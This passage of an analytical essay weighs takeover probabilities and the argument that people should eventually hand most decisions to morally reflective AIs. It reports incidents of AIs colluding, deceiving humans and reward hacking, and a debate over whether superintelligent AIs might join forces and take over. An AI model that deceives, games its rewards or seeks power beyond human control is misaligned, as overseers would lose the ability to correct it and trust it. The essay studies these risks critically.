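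In April 2024, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* compared AIs to genetically engineered humans who are more intelligent than everyone else. Barnett expects that such humans would mostly work within existing institutions. If AIs did the same, Greenblatt's estimate wouldn't apply to them, because it covers only AIs that take over by breaking the law or subverting the normal transfer of power. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance of such a takeover.

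When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett gave the following, though he hadn't thought about them much.

| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AIs with the values people intended | 100% | 50% |
| AIs with other values | 15% | 25% |

Barnett's figure of 15% is inside Greenblatt's range, so they disagree less about AI rule than their arguments suggest. Their main disagreement is about delay. Barnett cares most about the people, relationships and values that exist now, and much of this will be gone in a century whoever is in charge. On his figures, waiting a century to be certain of good AIs would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting them today was below about 41%. Greenblatt thinks that people who care mainly about the long-term future would keep waiting as long as each extra year reduced the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

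These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt said he had spent about one working day on the question. If AI rule were worth 20% of broad human control and a typical dictator's rule 10%, Greenblatt and Davidson could both be right.

### Handing over power on purpose

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, as long as those AIs think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. He thinks such AIs could be wiser and kinder than people, and could decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

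He requires strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, either from their behaviour when they could have got away with misbehaving or from inspection of their inner workings. They should be excellent philosophers, with stable preferences but no wish to make their current values permanent. Before they make most of the decisions, they should also be far more intelligent than people, have done well at smaller jobs such as running a company, and have spent a period advising humans on larger ones.

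Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the "optimal world", all resources are used according to the right values. In the "compromise world", they are used according to a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the "unguided world", no particular values guide their use, much as today. He guesses that the compromise world is less than a tenth as valuable as the optimal world, and that the unguided world is less than a tenth as valuable as the compromise world. He expects a successful handover to AIs to lead to the optimal world if there are moral truths and to the compromise world if there aren't. He thinks human control would probably lead to the unguided world.

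Suppose the three worlds are worth 100, 10 and 1, and a failed handover is worth nothing. Handing over is then better than keeping control if the chance of success is above 1% when there are moral truths, or above 10% when there aren't. His ranking alone would therefore justify gambles that his own conditions forbid. He could reply that a failed handover might be much worse than nothing, or that people who wait can still hand over later. But he also worries that efforts to prevent a handover in the short term might prevent it permanently.

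Bentham's Bulldog puts a low value on the unguided world because he doubts, as *Better Futures* does, that people would do the right thing even if they knew what it was. For example, he expects most people would ignore an AI's advice to reduce the suffering of wild animals. He therefore rejects leaving humans in charge with AIs as advisers, and says that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. However, people don't agree about what counts as a good future in the way that chess players agree about what counts as winning. The unguided world might also be much better than Bentham's Bulldog thinks if Greenblatt is right that a generous minority could buy most of the computing power.

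His estimate for the compromise world may be too high. He imagines a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to the supporters it would have after reflection, and he expects the result to be great by every reasonable standard. The two planners who disagreed about population ethics are a counterexample. When each could fall back on half the resources, the second planner considered any deal that the first would accept worse than an empty universe.

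### Would people lose their say?

A successful handover would leave humans without a say in most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, so letting only humans hold power would leave far more minds without a say. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds the vote and let their numbers grow. He also suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He doubts that having a say is valuable in itself, since children can't vote and nobody expects the public to choose cancer treatments.

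The voting proposal has a serious flaw if minds can copy themselves. Whoever owned the most computers could create the most voters, so a would-be dictator might win a legal election. Bentham's Bulldog would restrict AIs that serve one narrow interest. He also suggests that governments might act on a plan only if the leading companies' AIs all agreed on it, with investigators checking for collusion. But those AIs might agree because they had learned from similar text. In an advertisement for one company's model, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, says that the model and two rival models gave substantially the same answers to questions about AI governance.

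On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects people to rely on superintelligent AIs to make sense of the world and manage their votes and money. He worries that the principles companies now give their AIs won't make them true advocates for each user. If AIs were such advocates, many people could keep real power even though AIs did most of the thinking. But the planter's AI would then serve the planter, and Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that would refuse.

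### What if the AIs reached alien conclusions?

AIs that thought carefully about ethics might decide on a future that no human wants. Bentham's Bulldog replies, much as Hanson does, that human values will become alien anyway given enough time, unless somebody locks them in, which he finds frightening. This is a good reply to anyone who expects human control to preserve today's values forever, but it is weaker against someone who wants change to be slow enough for people to notice mistakes and argue about them.

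Like Yudkowsky, he thinks that what people would want if they knew more should guide what happens now. If there are moral truths, wiser versions of ourselves would care about them. If there are none, the AIs would try to satisfy an improved compromise between human values and would have no reason to force those values into a tidy system that people disliked.

This only works if the AIs can tell whether there are moral truths, and if people can tell whether the AIs are right. Bentham's Bulldog would first check that the AIs were good at philosophy, perhaps by surveying professional philosophers, and then ask the AIs about this. Such a survey would be useful while philosophers could still follow the AIs' reasoning, but least useful for conclusions beyond human understanding, which are a large part of his reason for handing control to AIs.

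He would like a legal process for taking power back after an early handover, though it would work only while the AIs were willing to obey it. One of Davidson's readers suggested a more cautious arrangement in which an AI served as a guardian for a fixed term, after which people could replace it. Its mind would not change during the term, so power could not corrupt it. But it also couldn't improve its values through reflection, which is the main thing Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to do.

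### Are AIs already more virtuous than people?

Bentham's Bulldog claims that AIs are "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". He would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to do the job. Forethought's note is also positive about the AIs of early 2025.

Current AIs seem kind in conversation, but that kindness requires no sacrifice from them. One of Davidson's readers guessed that Claude would be more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western adult in simulated tests, but added that it had no money to gain or lose. Another compared AIs to restaurant chains, which may offer better service than a small owner because they have more reputation to protect. Davidson replied that this pressure is much stronger for AIs, since one scandal reflects on millions of copies. That pressure may keep AIs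 polite while companies control them, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that no longer answered to a company.

By 2026 there was also evidence about how AIs behave when given a task. Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Greenblatt covers recent incidents in which AIs colluded and deceived humans, and few people would call a colleague virtuous for deceiving them to meet a target. The interview also discusses a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel, the host, describes it as a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

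These incidents don't show that AIs behave worse than people. AIs carry out a huge number of tasks, and for a fair comparison we would need to know how often humans cheat given the same work and opportunities. Reward hacking involves no spite or cruelty, so it fits Davidson's view that AIs are less likely than a human dictator to hurt people for its own sake. But it is roughly what we would expect from his caveat about automated training, because the AI's drive to succeed outweighs its respect for what people wanted.

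The incidents weaken the claim about present AIs more than the case for a future handover. Bentham's Bulldog requires AIs to behave well in important situations where they could misbehave, and AIs that deceive people to complete a task don't meet that requirement. Patel and Greenblatt debated at length whether such behaviour would lead superintelligent AIs to join forces and take over the world. If it might, voters and courts would need to keep the power to overrule even AIs that seemed perfectly friendly.

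Keeping that power long enough to test the AIs properly could be difficult. Greenblatt expects AIs to take over AI research completely in about 2030 or 2031, and thinks this could produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year. At that pace, an AI that spent two years proving it could run a company honestly would be long out of date by the end, and its successors might have quite different motives. Bentham's Bulldog sees the speed of change as a reason to let AIs decide, but rapid change would also leave people less time to find out which AIs they could trust.
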